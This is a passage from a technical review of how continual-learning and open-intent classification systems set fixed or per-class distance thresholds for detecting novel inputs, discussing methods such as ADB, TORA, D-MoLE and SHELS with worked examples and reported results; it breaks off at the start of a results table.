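A single threshold works if the system first subtracts each task's average distance and divides by that task's standard deviation. A cut-off of 2 on the rescaled distance then suits both tasks. This is the same rule as a cut-off of 5 for A and 10 for B on the original distances, so the system has an adaptive boundary, fitted to each task, even if its code contains only one threshold.

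Mahalanobis distance does some of this rescaling. With an accurate covariance for each class, the typical distance in 768 dimensions is about 28 for every class, however widely the class spreads. If the classes share one covariance, their typical distances differ again. For example, if one class has a variance of 1 in every direction and another with the same number of samples has a variance of 4, the pooled variance is 2.5, and the typical distances are about 17.5 and 35. Some methods address this by learning a separate radius for each class.

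### The effect of adding tasks

A fixed threshold also lets in more novel inputs as tasks accumulate, even if all tasks have the same spread and further training leaves the features where they were. The system accepts an input that falls inside any one of its task regions, so every new task gives the mushroom another chance. If each of 50 regions independently accepts 1% of novel inputs, the share that gets in somewhere is

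$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39.5\%$$

If each task's region independently accepts 1% of novel inputs, the chance that at least one of ten regions accepts a given novel input is 9.6%. To keep the total at 1% with 50 tasks, each region could accept only about one novel input in 5,000, and a threshold that tight would probably reject many known inputs too.

Independence here means that acceptance by one region doesn't change the chance of acceptance by another. Real regions are unlikely to be independent, since a picture that passes for one kind of plant may well pass for another. If each of the 50 regions accepts 1% of inputs, the share accepted by at least one region can range from 1%, when they all accept the same inputs, to 50%, when no two accept the same input. The calculation therefore shows the direction of the effect, but the size depends on how much the regions overlap.

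### Evidence that the best cut-off differs by task

The clearest measurements come from outside continual learning. Bendou, Pasdeloup and colleagues (2024), in *LLM meets Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot One-Class Classification*, used CLIP, a network that maps images and text into the same feature space. Their system gets only a class name, such as "finch", and must accept photographs of finches and reject everything else. It accepts an image if the cosine similarity between the image and the name exceeds a threshold.

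They built 1,000 such tasks from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and chose the one threshold that gave the best results over all of them. They then varied the threshold on six other datasets. One of these, iNaturalist, arranges living things in a tree, so the same images can test narrow classes such as a single species and broad ones such as "plants". Images had lower similarity to their broad classes than to their narrow ones, so a threshold that suits a species is too strict for plants. The ImageNet threshold was close to the best for some levels of the tree but far from the best for others. The range of thresholds that worked well was wide for scenes and satellite photographs but narrow for textures.

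However, adapting the threshold to each class did not automatically help. Bendou and colleagues asked a language model for ten things that look like the target, averaged their text features, and accepted an image if it was closer to the target's name than to that average. They scored the method with macro F1, which balances performance on images the system should accept and images it should reject.

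| Threshold | Average macro F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed, from ImageNet | 78.8 |
| Adapted to each class and image | 66.2 |
| Average of the two | 79.6 |

The adapted threshold does badly alone because it compares two similarities without requiring either to be high. A photograph of a car is accepted as a finch if it is slightly closer to "finch" than to the look-alikes. Adding the fixed threshold prevents this. Adding it also raised the score of CLIPN, an existing method, from 62.7% to 76.7%. So the best threshold differs by task, but a poor estimate of it can be much worse than one shared threshold. In this study, even the best combination gained less than a point. The model was frozen and handled one class at a time, so the result does not show how a fixed threshold performs over a sequence of tasks.

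*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) tests a gate that pools a new task with an earlier one if their similarity exceeds a threshold. On one sequence of eight gradually changing tasks, any threshold between about 0.55 and 0.8 worked well. But across sequences that differed in how similar their tasks stayed to each other, a single fixed threshold gave an average error up to 0.34 away from the best achievable. A rule that pooled tasks only when this reduced the error on held-out data stayed within 0.05 of the best. A threshold that works well on the sequence used to choose it can therefore fail on another.

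### TORA's 84.5-degree rule

*Task-Oriented Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning in Text Classification* (Sanchez Lopez, Morales Manzanares and Escalante, 2026) describes TORA, a system that uses one fixed angle to decide whether training on a new task should start from an old task's adapter or from scratch. TORA does not use this angle to sort individual inputs.

TORA first trains an adapter on the new task for one pass through the data. It then finds the main directions in which the stored adapters' weights differ. Each adapter's position along these directions is its "fingerprint", a list of 144 numbers. TORA measures the angle between the new fingerprint and every stored one, then averages the three smallest angles. If the average is below 84.5 degrees, training starts from the closest old adapter. Otherwise, it starts from random weights.

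The threshold came from the same 15 text-classification tasks that TORA was then tested on. Sanchez Lopez and colleagues computed the angles for all 15, tried averaging over the nearest one to five adapters, and found that three best separated the tasks that benefited from an old adapter from those that did not. AG News, a set of news articles, averaged 84.41 degrees and was below the threshold, while SST-2, a set of film reviews, averaged 84.75 and was above it. Only a threshold within that third of a degree gives the same 15 decisions, and the researchers held back no other tasks to check it.

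There is also little evidence that the threshold is in the right place. When the researchers forced the three tasks above it to start from an old adapter, all three took longer to train, but accuracy fell on only one, from 65.2% to 62.8%, and did not change on the other two. They list accuracy gains for ten of the 12 tasks below the threshold, but not for AG News, the task closest to it.

The decision also depends on which adapters the system already has. In a simulation of 100,000 random task orders, AG News started from scratch in 69%, although the rule assigns it an old adapter when all the other adapters are already stored. SST-2 depended much less on the order, starting from scratch in 99.5%.

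Longer sequences should have the opposite effect, for much the same reason as in the 50-task example. If the fingerprints were random directions in 144 dimensions, the three closest of 14 would average about 84 degrees from a new one, and the three closest of 50 about 81. Real fingerprints are not random, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that with 50 stored adapters even an unrelated task could fall below 84.5 degrees by chance. Sanchez Lopez and colleagues list the static threshold as a possible limitation in longer sequences.

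### When the exact value matters little

A fixed threshold is safe if the scores fall into two groups with a wide gap between them. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) describes a system that adds capacity when a new task's novelty score exceeds a cut-off. Tasks that fully overlapped with earlier ones scored about 0.1 and tasks with no overlap scored 1.0, so cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5 led to the same decisions. The paper describes these decisions as robust for cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7. But its half-overlapping task scored between 0.66 and 0.76, so a cut-off of 0.7 falls within that task's range of scores. A sequence with many partly related tasks would have no obvious cut-off.

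*Dynamic Mixture of Curriculum LoRA Experts for Continual Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces D-MoLE, a system that at first looks like stronger evidence for a shared threshold. It trains an image-and-text model on nine tasks in turn, such as captioning photographs and answering questions about book covers. Each task has an autoencoder and a cut-off for that autoencoder's reconstruction error. At test time, the system discards tasks whose error exceeds their cut-off and uses the adapters of the two best remaining matches. If no task remains, it uses the pre-trained model alone.

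Ge and colleagues use the same rule for every task but fit a separate cut-off to each, set moderately above the range of errors on that task's own training data. To test sensitivity, they multiplied all nine cut-offs by the same factor, from 0.1 to 10. The average score stayed between 80.3 and 82.2. Accuracy on OCR-VQA, which asks about text in images, changed more, falling from 62.9% to 53.8% with the tightest cut-offs and to 57.8% with the loosest.

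The ranking explains much of this stability, because the system still picks the two tasks with the lowest errors when looser cut-offs let more tasks through. More surprisingly, one captioning task still scored 148.6 with cut-offs at a tenth of their original size, while the pre-trained model alone scores 50.5 on it. Few of its inputs can have been rejected, so the original cut-offs were probably very loose for that task. Loose cut-offs do little harm when every input comes from a learned task, as in this test, but they can accept novel inputs, a risk the test did not measure.

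Accuracy can also stay stable because the threshold is hardly in use, so accuracy alone does not show whether a setting is reasonable. *Test-Time Adaptation of Reasoning Strategies with Bayesian Nonparametric Memory* (2026) describes a memory that opens a new entry when a problem's novelty score exceeds a cut-off chosen by trial. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a cut-off of 0.5 opened 11 entries this way and gave an accuracy of 26.6%. At 0.7 the novelty check opened none, but accuracy was still 26.1% because a periodic clean-up also created new entries.

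### Training the tasks to have equal regions

Another approach makes the assumption of equal spread true by design. *Global Pre-fixing, Local Adjusting* (Tang, Wang and Chen, 2025) scales every feature vector to length 1 and assigns each task a region of the resulting sphere before training. The centres of the regions are equally spaced, and training pulls each task's features towards its own centre.

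The size of a region depends on how similar the features of different classes within the task are. Training penalises any similarity below a threshold $k$, which stops the classes from spreading too far apart. If a task has $C$ classes and every pair ends up with similarity exactly $k$, the class points lie at equal distances from each other on a smaller sphere of radius

$$\rho = \sqrt{\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{C}\right)(1-k)}$$

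Seen from the centre of the large sphere, the region extends $\arcsin \rho$ from its middle. Two neighbouring regions whose centres are an angle $\theta$ apart do not overlap if each extends at most $\theta/2$. Solving for $k$ gives

$$k \geq 1 - \frac{C}{C-1}\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\theta}{2}\right)$$

Because the centres are equally spaced, $\theta$ is the same for every pair of tasks, and so is the smallest allowed $k$. With five tasks, the centres are 104.5 degrees apart. If each task has two classes, $k$ must be at least −0.25.

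The equality depends on the tasks having the same number of classes. With 20 classes per task, the smallest $k$ is 0.34, so a sequence that mixed small and large tasks would need different thresholds. The derivation also assumes balanced classes and a number of tasks fixed in advance, although overestimating that number made little difference in the experiments. The features must also stay in their regions during later training, which the method encourages by penalizing movement of replayed examples.

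Forcing every task into an equal region is a drawback when tasks need different amounts of room. Added to Co2L, an existing continual learner, with 200 stored images, the full method raised class-incremental accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.6% to 70.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has ten tasks of 20 classes, accuracy rose only from 13.9% to 14.3%, which Tang and colleagues attribute to crowding many similar classes into a small region. Without the penalty on movement, the equal regions raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 67.3%, so they account for only part of the gain on that dataset.

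All of these results are for classifying learned tasks. The threshold $k$ shapes the features during training but is not used to reject inputs. The same geometry would allow a single rejection rule, such as flagging any input more than 52 degrees from every centre in the five-task case. But Tang and colleagues did not test such a rule, and their derivation does not cover where images from unlearned tasks would fall in the feature space.

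### What AUROC and FPR95 leave untested

Much of the literature avoids choosing a cut-off. *What Information Matters?* (2026), on detecting novel data in graphs, describes AUROC and FPR95 as advantageous because they require no threshold. That helps when comparing scores, but a deployed system needs a cut-off, and *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), on arc welding, calls that choice critical in real applications.

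Unequal spread can lower the AUROC, so a low AUROC can indicate that raw distances are not comparable between tasks. Take tasks A and B again, with equally many images of each, and suppose that all novel inputs lie at distance 7 from A and far from B. Nearly all images from A lie within distance 7 of their own task, but only 16% of images from B do, so the AUROC is 58%. Rescaling the distances for each task would raise it to almost 100%.

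How closely a designer could reproduce the FPR95 cut-off in advance depends on the convention. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) uses the 95th percentile of the known inputs' test scores, and held-out known data would give a fair approximation of that. The opposite convention sets the cut-off from the scores of unseen inputs, which the designer would not have in advance.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, measured how detectors perform when the cut-off is fixed. They tested ODIN and SNGP, two detectors for networks trained on CIFAR-10. SNGP trains the network to preserve distances between inputs. The novel images came from Tiny ImageNet, LSUN (scenes) and SVHN (house numbers). They set one cut-off to keep 95% of known images and chose the other using CIFAR-100 as a sample of novel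 images.

| Detector and novel images | AUROC (%) | Novel accepted, cut-off keeps 95% of known (%) | Novel accepted, cut-off from CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, Tiny ImageNet | 99.1 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| ODIN, LSUN | 97.9 | 11.4 | 1.9 |
| ODIN, SVHN | 89.9 | 50.9 | 17.0 |
| SNGP, Tiny ImageNet | 97.4 | 14.1 | 3.2 |
| SNGP, LSUN | 99.1 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| SNGP, SVHN | 99.1 | 5.0 | 0.8 |

With the first cut-off, ODIN accepted 4% of one kind of novel image and 51% of another. The CIFAR-100 cut-off accepted far fewer novel images, but it wrongly rejected 19.6% of known images with ODIN and 16.2% with SNGP. SNGP had an AUROC of 99% on house numbers, and a cut-off tuned to those images would have accepted only about 5% of them and rejected about 5% of known images. It rejected more known images because the cut-off came from a different sample of novel images.

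Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing one threshold from known data or a separate validation set, then using it unchanged on every novel dataset. Continual learning needs a stricter version of that test. Experimenters who compute FPR95 after each task set a new threshold each time, using test images from every task learned so far, including tasks whose data the system no longer has. To test a fixed threshold, they would have to set it after the first task, keep it unchanged, and report both kinds of error for each task as the sequence continues.

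## Learning a separate radius around each known class

When some classes are more spread out than others, a system can learn a separate distance limit for each class from that class's examples. *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (Zhang, Xu and Lin, 2020) does this for dialogue systems with a method called ADB. Other researchers have since built several variants.

The inputs are short messages, and the classes are intents, the things users want done. For example, someone might ask an assistant to name a song when it has only learned to book flights and reserve restaurant tables. ADB surrounds each known intent with a ball in feature space and flags any message that falls outside every ball.

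ADB learns all its known classes at once from static data, so its results do not show what happens when classes arrive over time. But the design would be convenient for continual learning, because each radius is one stored number and depends only on its own class's examples.

### How ADB learns the radii

Zhang and colleagues start with BERT, a pre-trained language model, and train its last layer and one added layer to classify the known intents with an ordinary softmax loss. They then compute the prototype of each class $k$, which they call its centroid $c_k$. After that, they keep the network and the centroids fixed and learn only the radii.

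A radius $\Delta_k$ has to be positive, so the method learns an unrestricted number $\hat\Delta_k$ and converts it with a function called softplus:

$$\Delta_k = \log\left(1 + e^{\hat\Delta_k}\right)$$

A parameter of −2 gives a radius of 0.13, 0 gives 0.69, and 10 gives almost exactly 10. The parameters start as random draws from a standard normal distribution, so the balls start small.

The best radius balances two risks. Empirical risk is the error on known training data, which here means known messages left outside their ball. Open space risk is the risk of treating inputs as known in regions far from any training data. Scheirer and colleagues, who introduced it in 2013, measure it as the share of the region labelled "known" that lies far from the known examples. A linear classifier accepts everything on one side of a plane, however far away, whereas a ball has a limited volume. In high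 dimensions, however, that volume grows very quickly with the radius. With 768 features, a 1% larger radius gives about 2,000 times the volume, although false acceptances rise far less because real messages occupy so little of the space.

ADB has no novel messages to train on, so it cannot measure open space risk directly. Its loss instead treats every training example inside the ball as a reason to shrink it:

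$$\mathcal{L}_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\delta_i\,(d_i - \Delta_{y_i}) + (1-\delta_i)\,(\Delta_{y_i} - d_i)\Big]$$

Here $d_i$ is the Euclidean distance from example $i$ to the centroid of its own class $y_i$, and $\delta_i$ is 1 if the example lies outside the ball and 0 otherwise. Examples outside make the radius grow, and examples inside make it shrink.

At test time, the system applies this rule to the feature vector $z$ of a new message:

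$$\hat y = \begin{cases}\text{novel} & \text{if } \lVert z - c_k\rVert > \Delta_k \text{ for every } k\\[2pt] \arg\min_k \lVert z - c_k\rVert & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When balls differ in size, the rule can assign a message to a class whose ball doesn't contain it. Suppose the flight intent has a radius of 1 and the restaurant intent a radius of 5, and a message lies 2 from the flight centroid and 4 from the restaurant centroid. The system accepts the message because it is inside the restaurant ball, but labels it a flight request because the flight centroid is closer. The method in a 2022 follow-up by some of the same researchers finds the nearest centroid first and then checks only that class's radius, so it would flag this message.

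### The loss settles at the median distance

Both halves of the loss are the absolute difference between a distance and the radius, so each class contributes $|d_i - \Delta_k|$ for each of its examples. The value that minimises a sum of absolute differences is the median. The gradient shows how training gets there:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_b}{\partial \hat\Delta_k} \;\propto\; \frac{n_{\text{in}} - n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-\hat\Delta_k}}$$

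The last factor comes from the softplus and is always positive, so it affects only how fast the radius changes. The direction of the change depends on whether more of the class's examples are inside or outside the radius, not on how far away they are.

For example, a class might have five training examples at distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. At a radius of 2.5, two examples are inside and three outside, so the ball grows. At 3.5, three are inside and two outside, so it shrinks. The radius settles at 3, where the absolute differences between the radius and the five distances add up to 11, compared with 12 at a radius of 4 and 30 at a radius of 10. Moving the farthest example from 10 to 100 would not change the radius.

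A radius set at the median distance leaves about half of the class's training examples outside the ball. But Zhang and colleagues want the balls to enclose as many known examples as possible, and they report that the learned balls contain most of them.

The test scores also conflict with the formula. The F1 score of a class combines precision (the share of messages given that label that really belong to it) and recall (the share of the class's messages that get the label):

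$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a system rejected half of all known test messages, its recall could be at most 50% and its F1 at most 67%, even with perfect precision. ADB's average F1 on known classes ranged from 71% to 89% across the paper's nine main settings. Where it reached 89%, ADB must have accepted and correctly labelled at least 79% of known messages.

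The follow-up paper instead describes a balance between the summed distances of the examples inside and outside. That would put the radius at the mean distance, which is 4 in the example, because the gaps between the radius and the examples' distances add up to 6 on each side. But the paper gives the same gradient, which depends on the number of examples on each side. Even a radius at the mean would usually exclude a large share of the class.

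Early stopping is an unlikely explanation. The radii start small and grow, so stopping early would normally leave them below the median, unless they overshot it and training ended before they came back. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, is a more plausible explanation. If it were active while the radii were learned, it would add noise to the features and push the training examples away from their centroids. A radius set at the median of these larger distances could then enclose most messages at test time, when dropout is off. The ADB paper mentions neither early stopping nor dropout, so this is only a guess.

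Later work suggests that the learned radii are larger than the median. In *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set each ball to enclose a chosen share of its class's training examples, instead of learning the radius with a loss. They used OOS, a dataset of requests to an assistant, and trained their own features. The table gives the average F1 over all classes, with novel messages counted as one extra class.

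| Boundary | 25% of classes known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls enclosing 80% | 72.3 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| Balls enclosing 90% | 79.3 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Balls enclosing 97.5% | 83.2 | 85.1 | 87.0 |
| Balls enclosing 100% | 80.1 | 86.6 | 89.3 |
| ADB, with its own features | 79.2 | 85.8 | 88.8 |

Balls enclosing 80% of the training examples do much worse than ADB, and balls enclosing half would presumably do even worse. ADB's scores look like those of balls that enclose nearly all the examples, although the comparison with ADB is indirect because the features differ.

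Zou and colleagues also put ADB's shrinking term into their own method, which learns ellipsoids instead of balls. With 25% of classes known, F1 fell from 84.5% to 37.4%. They attribute the drop to the term ignoring how classes relate to each other. The drop also suggests that ADB's good results depend on something besides the loss. None of these papers explains the gap between the formula and the scores.

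### Results on three sets of messages

Zhang and colleagues tested ADB on BANKING (13,083 customer queries covering 77 intents), OOS (150 intents, plus 1,200 queries that fit none of them) and StackOverflow (20,000 titles of programming questions in 20 classes). They treated 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes as known, removed the rest from training, and restored them at test time as a single novel class. They averaged each result over ten runs.

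With 25% of classes known, ADB's accuracy on BANKING was 78.85%, compared with 64.21% for the best of four earlier methods. On StackOverflow, the figures were 86.72% and 47.84%. With 75% known, ADB's lead shrank to about 3 percentage points on BANKING and 8 on StackOverflow.

Accuracy is a poor measure when only a quarter of the classes are known, because most test queries are then novel. A system that flagged every BANKING query as novel would score about 75%, well above the best earlier method and only 4 points below ADB. Average F1 is more informative, since such a system would get zero on every known class.

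The leads in F1 depended heavily on which methods were compared. The follow-up paper, *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022), reran ADB on a common software platform and added more methods for comparison. These are the F1 scores with 25% of classes known, excluding the follow-up's new method.

| Dataset | ADB, 2020 | Best other method, 2020 | ADB, 2022 | Best other method, 2022 |
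|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING | 71.6 | 61.4 | 71.6 | 68.4 |
| OOS | 77.2 | 71.2 | 78.2 | 78.1 |
| StackOverflow | 80.8 | 52.1 | 79.9 | 62.6 |

ADB's lead fell from 10 points to 3 on BANKING and from 6 to almost nothing on OOS. It stayed large on StackOverflow.

Even that large lead isn't clear evidence for separate radii, because the methods all used BERT but differed in both the score and the boundary. One competitor flagged a message if its largest softmax probability was below 0.5. ADB could have beaten it because distance is a better score than softmax probability, because separate radii are better than one cut-off, or for both reasons.

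A method with a single cut-off later did about as well as ADB. It trains features to cluster by class, then compares the density around a message with the density around its neighbours. In the 2025 reruns by Zou and colleagues, its F1, averaged over the three proportions of known classes, was 80.2% on BANKING, 83.9% on OOS and 83.1% on StackOverflow, compared with 80.0%, 84.6% and 83.7% for ADB. The density comparison already adjusts for spread, much like rescaling distances before applying a fixed threshold.

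### Changing only the size of the balls

One test in the original paper isolates the effect of the boundary better than the comparison with other methods does. Zhang and colleagues kept the trained features and centroids, multiplied all the learned radii by the same factor, and remeasured performance. Performance was best at the learned radii and was sensitive to changes in either direction. Smaller balls rejected too many known messages, and larger ones accepted too many novel ones.

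In later repetitions, the best radius was close to the learned one but not always equal to it. In the follow-up, which used different features, radii 1.25 times the learned size did slightly better than the learned radii with 75% of classes known, but worse with 25% or 50%. In *Effective Open Intent Classification with K-center Contrastive Learning and Adjustable Decision Boundary*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tried ADB's radii on another set of features and got the best result at 0.95 times the learned size. They concluded that ADB's balls are slightly too loose, which would be surprising if half of each class lay outside them.

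Multiplying every radius by the same factor shows that the overall size is about right, but not that the classes need different radii. Testing that would require replacing all the radii with one shared radius, tuned on known data, while keeping the same features. The ADB paper does not include that comparison.

### Better features with the same boundary loss

The 2022 follow-up introduced DA-ADB, which keeps ADB's boundary loss and changes how the network learns its features. For each training example, it compares the distance $d_a$ to the nearest centroid with the distance $d_b$ to the next nearest, and multiplies the feature vector by

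$$\gamma = e^{\,d_b - d_a}$$

An example at distances of 2 and 5 gets a factor of about 20, while one at 3.0 and 3.1 gets 1.1. The method then compresses the length of each vector to between 0 and 1 and uses a classifier whose scores grow with that length. Ambiguous examples therefore get low scores for every class, and the loss makes training concentrate on them.

Adding distance-aware training to ADB raised F1, averaged over the three proportions of known classes, from 79.7% to 80.6% on BANKING, from 84.1% to 84.7% on OOS and from 83.8% to 85.5% on StackOverflow. With 75% of classes known, F1 fell by about half a point on BANKING and OOS. Zhang and colleagues present ADB as the same method without this training, so the gains are evidence of better features and not of a better way to set the boundary.

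### Using other classes to set the radius

ADB sets each class's radius independently of the other classes. Liu and colleagues' method, CLAB, adds a rule that depends on nearby classes. For each training example, CLAB picks a random example from another class and measures its distance $d^-$ from the centroid of the training example's class. The ball shrinks if $d^- < \Delta_k + s$, because the other class is too close, and grows if $d^- > \Delta_k + e$. Between these limits, the other example has no effect. The margins $s$ and $e$ are set in advance, as is the weight $\eta$ of this rule relative to ADB's loss.

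The added rule also moves the balance away from the median. If $f$ is the share of other-class examples that are far enough away to make the ball grow and $n$ the share close enough to make it shrink, setting the combined gradient to zero gives the share $p$ of the class's own examples inside the ball:

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta}{2}\,(f - n)$$

An isolated class has $f = 1$ and $n = 0$, so a weight of 0.5 puts 75% of its examples inside the ball. With the distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the radius would be 4 instead of the median, 3. If the neighbours were close, the radius would shrink below the median.

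CLAB also changes the features. Its "K-center" training takes several examples of the same class, pulls every pair of them together, and pushes examples of other classes away. Liu and colleagues tested the new features and the new boundary separately, with 25% of classes known, so their effects can be compared. The figures are average F1 over all classes.

| Version | BANKING | OOS | StackOverflow |
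|---|---|---|---|
| ADB | 71.6 | 77.2 | 80.8 |
| New boundary rule only | 73.1 | 78.9 | 83.4 |
| New features only | 74.1 | 79.3 | 84.4 |
| Both | 75.9 | 81.3 | 86.0 |

On every dataset, the new features alone helped somewhat more than the new boundary rule alone, and using both worked best. But the ADB figures match those in the original paper, and CLAB did not keep its advantage over ADB when Zou and colleagues reran both methods on one platform. With 25% of classes known, CLAB scored slightly below ADB on BANKING and OOS, and 73.6% against ADB's 80.2% on StackOverflow. The rerun used a single set of margins and weights for all datasets, so different settings may explain some of the discrepancy.

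Lorenc, Gargiani and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Learning and Adaptive Boundary for Out-of-Domain Detection*, treat all the other known classes as if they were novel. They take features from a pre-trained sentence encoder and train a transformation that makes classes tighter and moves them apart, which is known as metric learning. For each class, they then increase the radius in steps until the following quantity reaches zero:

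$$F(r) = (\bar d_{\text{other}} - r) + \beta\,(\bar d_{\text{own}} - r)$$

Here $\bar d_{\text{own}}$ and $\bar d_{\text{other}}$ are the average distances from the class's centroid to its own examples and to those of all other classes. Solving for $r$ gives a weighted average of the two:

$$r = \frac{\bar d_{\text{other}} + \beta\,\bar d_{\text{own}}}{1+\beta}$$

Lorenc and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ to the number of other-class examples divided by the number of own examples. If all classes are the same size, $\beta$ is the number of other classes. If the average distances are 1 and 5, the radius is 3 with two known classes, 1.8 with five and 1.08 with 50. The balls shrink as the number of classes grows, even if nothing else changes. A continual learner would therefore have to recompute every radius whenever it learned a new class.

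With many classes, the published formula sets the radius close to the class's own average distance. A ball of that size would usually exclude a large share of the class, yet the method's F1 on known classes reached 92.3% on OOS with 75% of classes known, which requires a recall of at least 86%. A similar question arises for ADB. Coarse steps in the search or a few very distant examples might explain the high recall, but the paper does not discuss this.

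With 25% of classes known, the method's F1 over all classes was 85.9% on OOS and 78.9% on BANKING, 7 to 9 points above ADB's published scores. But the method used a different encoder from ADB, and F1 on known classes in OOS ranged from 81.0% to 85.6% across three encoders with the same boundary rule. With 75% of classes known, the method was worse than ADB at detecting novel messages on OOS, with a novel-class F1 of 78.4% against 83.9%.

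Ellipsoids allow the boundary to extend farther in some directions than in others. Zou and colleagues learn a matrix $A_k$ for each class and accept a message if

$$\lVert A_k(z - c_k)\rVert \leq \Delta_k$$

where $\Delta_k$ is now fixed at the class's average distance and only the matrix changes. It works like a Mahalanobis cut-off in which training chooses the shape directly. The ellipsoid grows to take in the class's own examples and shrinks away from artificial novel inputs, which the researchers make by mixing the features of messages from three different classes. Examples inside the boundary no longer push it inwards, so the loss has no built-in pull towards the median.

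On OOS, the ellipsoids reached an F1 of 84.5%, 88.6% and 90.2% with 25%, 50% and 75% of classes known. These scores are 1 to 2 points above the best balls in each setting, even though the balls had the advantage of a coverage level picked from the results. The ellipsoids need much more storage, however. Each class requires a 768 by 768 matrix, which takes up 2.4 MB at four bytes per number, while a ball needs only one number besides its centroid.

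### The few-shot class-incremental version

*Adaptive Decision Boundary for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) brings the term "adaptive decision boundary" into continual learning, but uses the boundary for a different purpose. In few-shot class-incremental learning, a system first learns many classes from plentiful data, then adds small groups of classes from a few examples each. On miniImageNet, a set of small photographs, the system starts with 60 classes and adds five at a time, with five images for each new class, until it has learned 100.

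Each class has a prototype $w_c$ and a learned multiplier $m_c$, and the system chooses the class with the highest adjusted cosine similarity:

$$\hat c = \arg\max_c\; m_c \cos\big(f(x), w_c\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.60 to "cat" and 0.58 to "dog", and the multipliers are 0.9 and 1.0. The adjusted scores are then 0.54 and 0.58, so the system classifies the image as "dog". Lowering the multiplier for "cat" moves the boundary towards that class, so more images are classified as "dog".

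The system learns the first classes' multipliers together with the network. When new classes arrive, it freezes the network and the old multipliers, then trains the new multipliers starting from the average of the old ones. An extra loss penalises multipliers that would make a typical member of a class harder to recognise.

The multipliers raised accuracy on miniImageNet after the last group of classes from 50.8% to 54.7%, and the extra loss raised it further to 55.4%. With both, accuracy was already 6.6 points higher after the first 60 classes, before the system had added any new ones, and the advantage shrank to 4.6 points by the end. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from better initial training, in which the features change along with the multipliers. The gain also depended on which system Li and colleagues added the method to. On CIFAR-100, the method raised one existing system's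 final accuracy by 8.4 points and another's by only 0.4.

All these scores measure how well the system separates classes it has already learned. The rule always assigns everything to one of these classes, so it cannot reject an input. With the multipliers above, it would label a mushroom "cat" if the similarities were 0.10 to "cat" and 0.05 to "dog". A minimum score would allow rejection, but Li and colleagues did not test one, so their results alone do not show that the method can detect inputs from unseen tasks.

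## Setting and revising boundaries as new tasks arrive

A continual learner usually has a task's data only while it trains on that task, so it must set the task's cut-off then or keep some data for later. Most systems use one of a few rules. Some take a quantile of the training distances, such as the distance that covers 80% of them, and others take the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Some learn the cut-off together with the features. Others treat each known class in turn as novel and look for the cut-off that would have detected it.

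### How much the choice of rule matters

The distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3.16, and ADB's loss gives a radius of 3 for them.

| Rule | Cut-off | Training examples inside |
|---|---|---|
| Median (ADB's loss) | 3 | 3 of 5 |
| 80% quantile | 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 7.2 | 4 of 5 |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 10.3 | 5 of 5 |

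All four rules are adaptive, since they fit the cut-off to this class's data, yet the largest cut-off is more than three times the smallest. A mushroom at distance 6 is novel under the first two rules and known under the other two. The result of comparing fixed and adaptive boundaries therefore depends heavily on which adaptive rule the researchers chose.

The rules also differ in how they treat outliers. If the farthest example moves from 10 to 100, the 80% quantile stays at 4, but the mean plus two standard deviations rises to 100. In any set of $n$ numbers, none can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the mean. With five examples that limit is two, so the mean-based rule can never exclude a training example.

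A quantile rule needs known data available before deployment, such as held-out training images. Conformal calibration adds a statistical guarantee under certain assumptions.

The exact distance threshold sometimes hardly matters. *Domain-Incremental Continual Learning for Robust and Efficient Keyword Spotting* (2026) describes a keyword-spotting system that adapts to new background noise. It accepts or rejects incoming samples by their distance from a class prototype, and thresholds from 1.7 to 2.4 gave about the same performance in every noisy setting. But the keywords stay the same as the noise changes, so this is weak evidence about detecting new words.

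### Finding the multiplier by holding out known classes

Gummadi, Kent and colleagues (2022), in *SHELS*, use a simple version of the standard-deviation rule. Their score is a similarity, so the cut-off for class $c$ lies below the mean:

$$\text{th}_c = \mu_c - \sigma_c$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for class $c$'s correctly classified training examples. The system finds the class with the highest score and compares that score only with that class's cut-off. If the scores are normally distributed, the rule rejects about 16% of the examples from each known class.

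Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez (2023), in *Continual Improvement of Threshold-Based Novelty Detection*, replace the single standard deviation with $\eta\sigma_c$ and search for the best $\eta$. They leave out one known class, train a model on the rest, and find the $\eta$ that best separates the left-out class from the others. They repeat this for every known class and average the resulting values of $\eta$. When the system later detects a new class, it calculates the $\eta$ that would have been best for that class and averages it with the old value. For example, if the starting value is 1.5 and the new class would have needed 0.9, the next value is 1.2, assuming equal weights.

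They tested the method on three sets of small images with ten classes each: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). Each run started with five known classes and added the others one at a time. The table gives the percentage of known images that the system accepted and classified correctly, and the percentage of novel images that it flagged.

| Dataset, known classes | Known, η = 1 | Known, fitted η | Novel, η = 1 | Novel, fitted η |
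|---|---|---|---|---|
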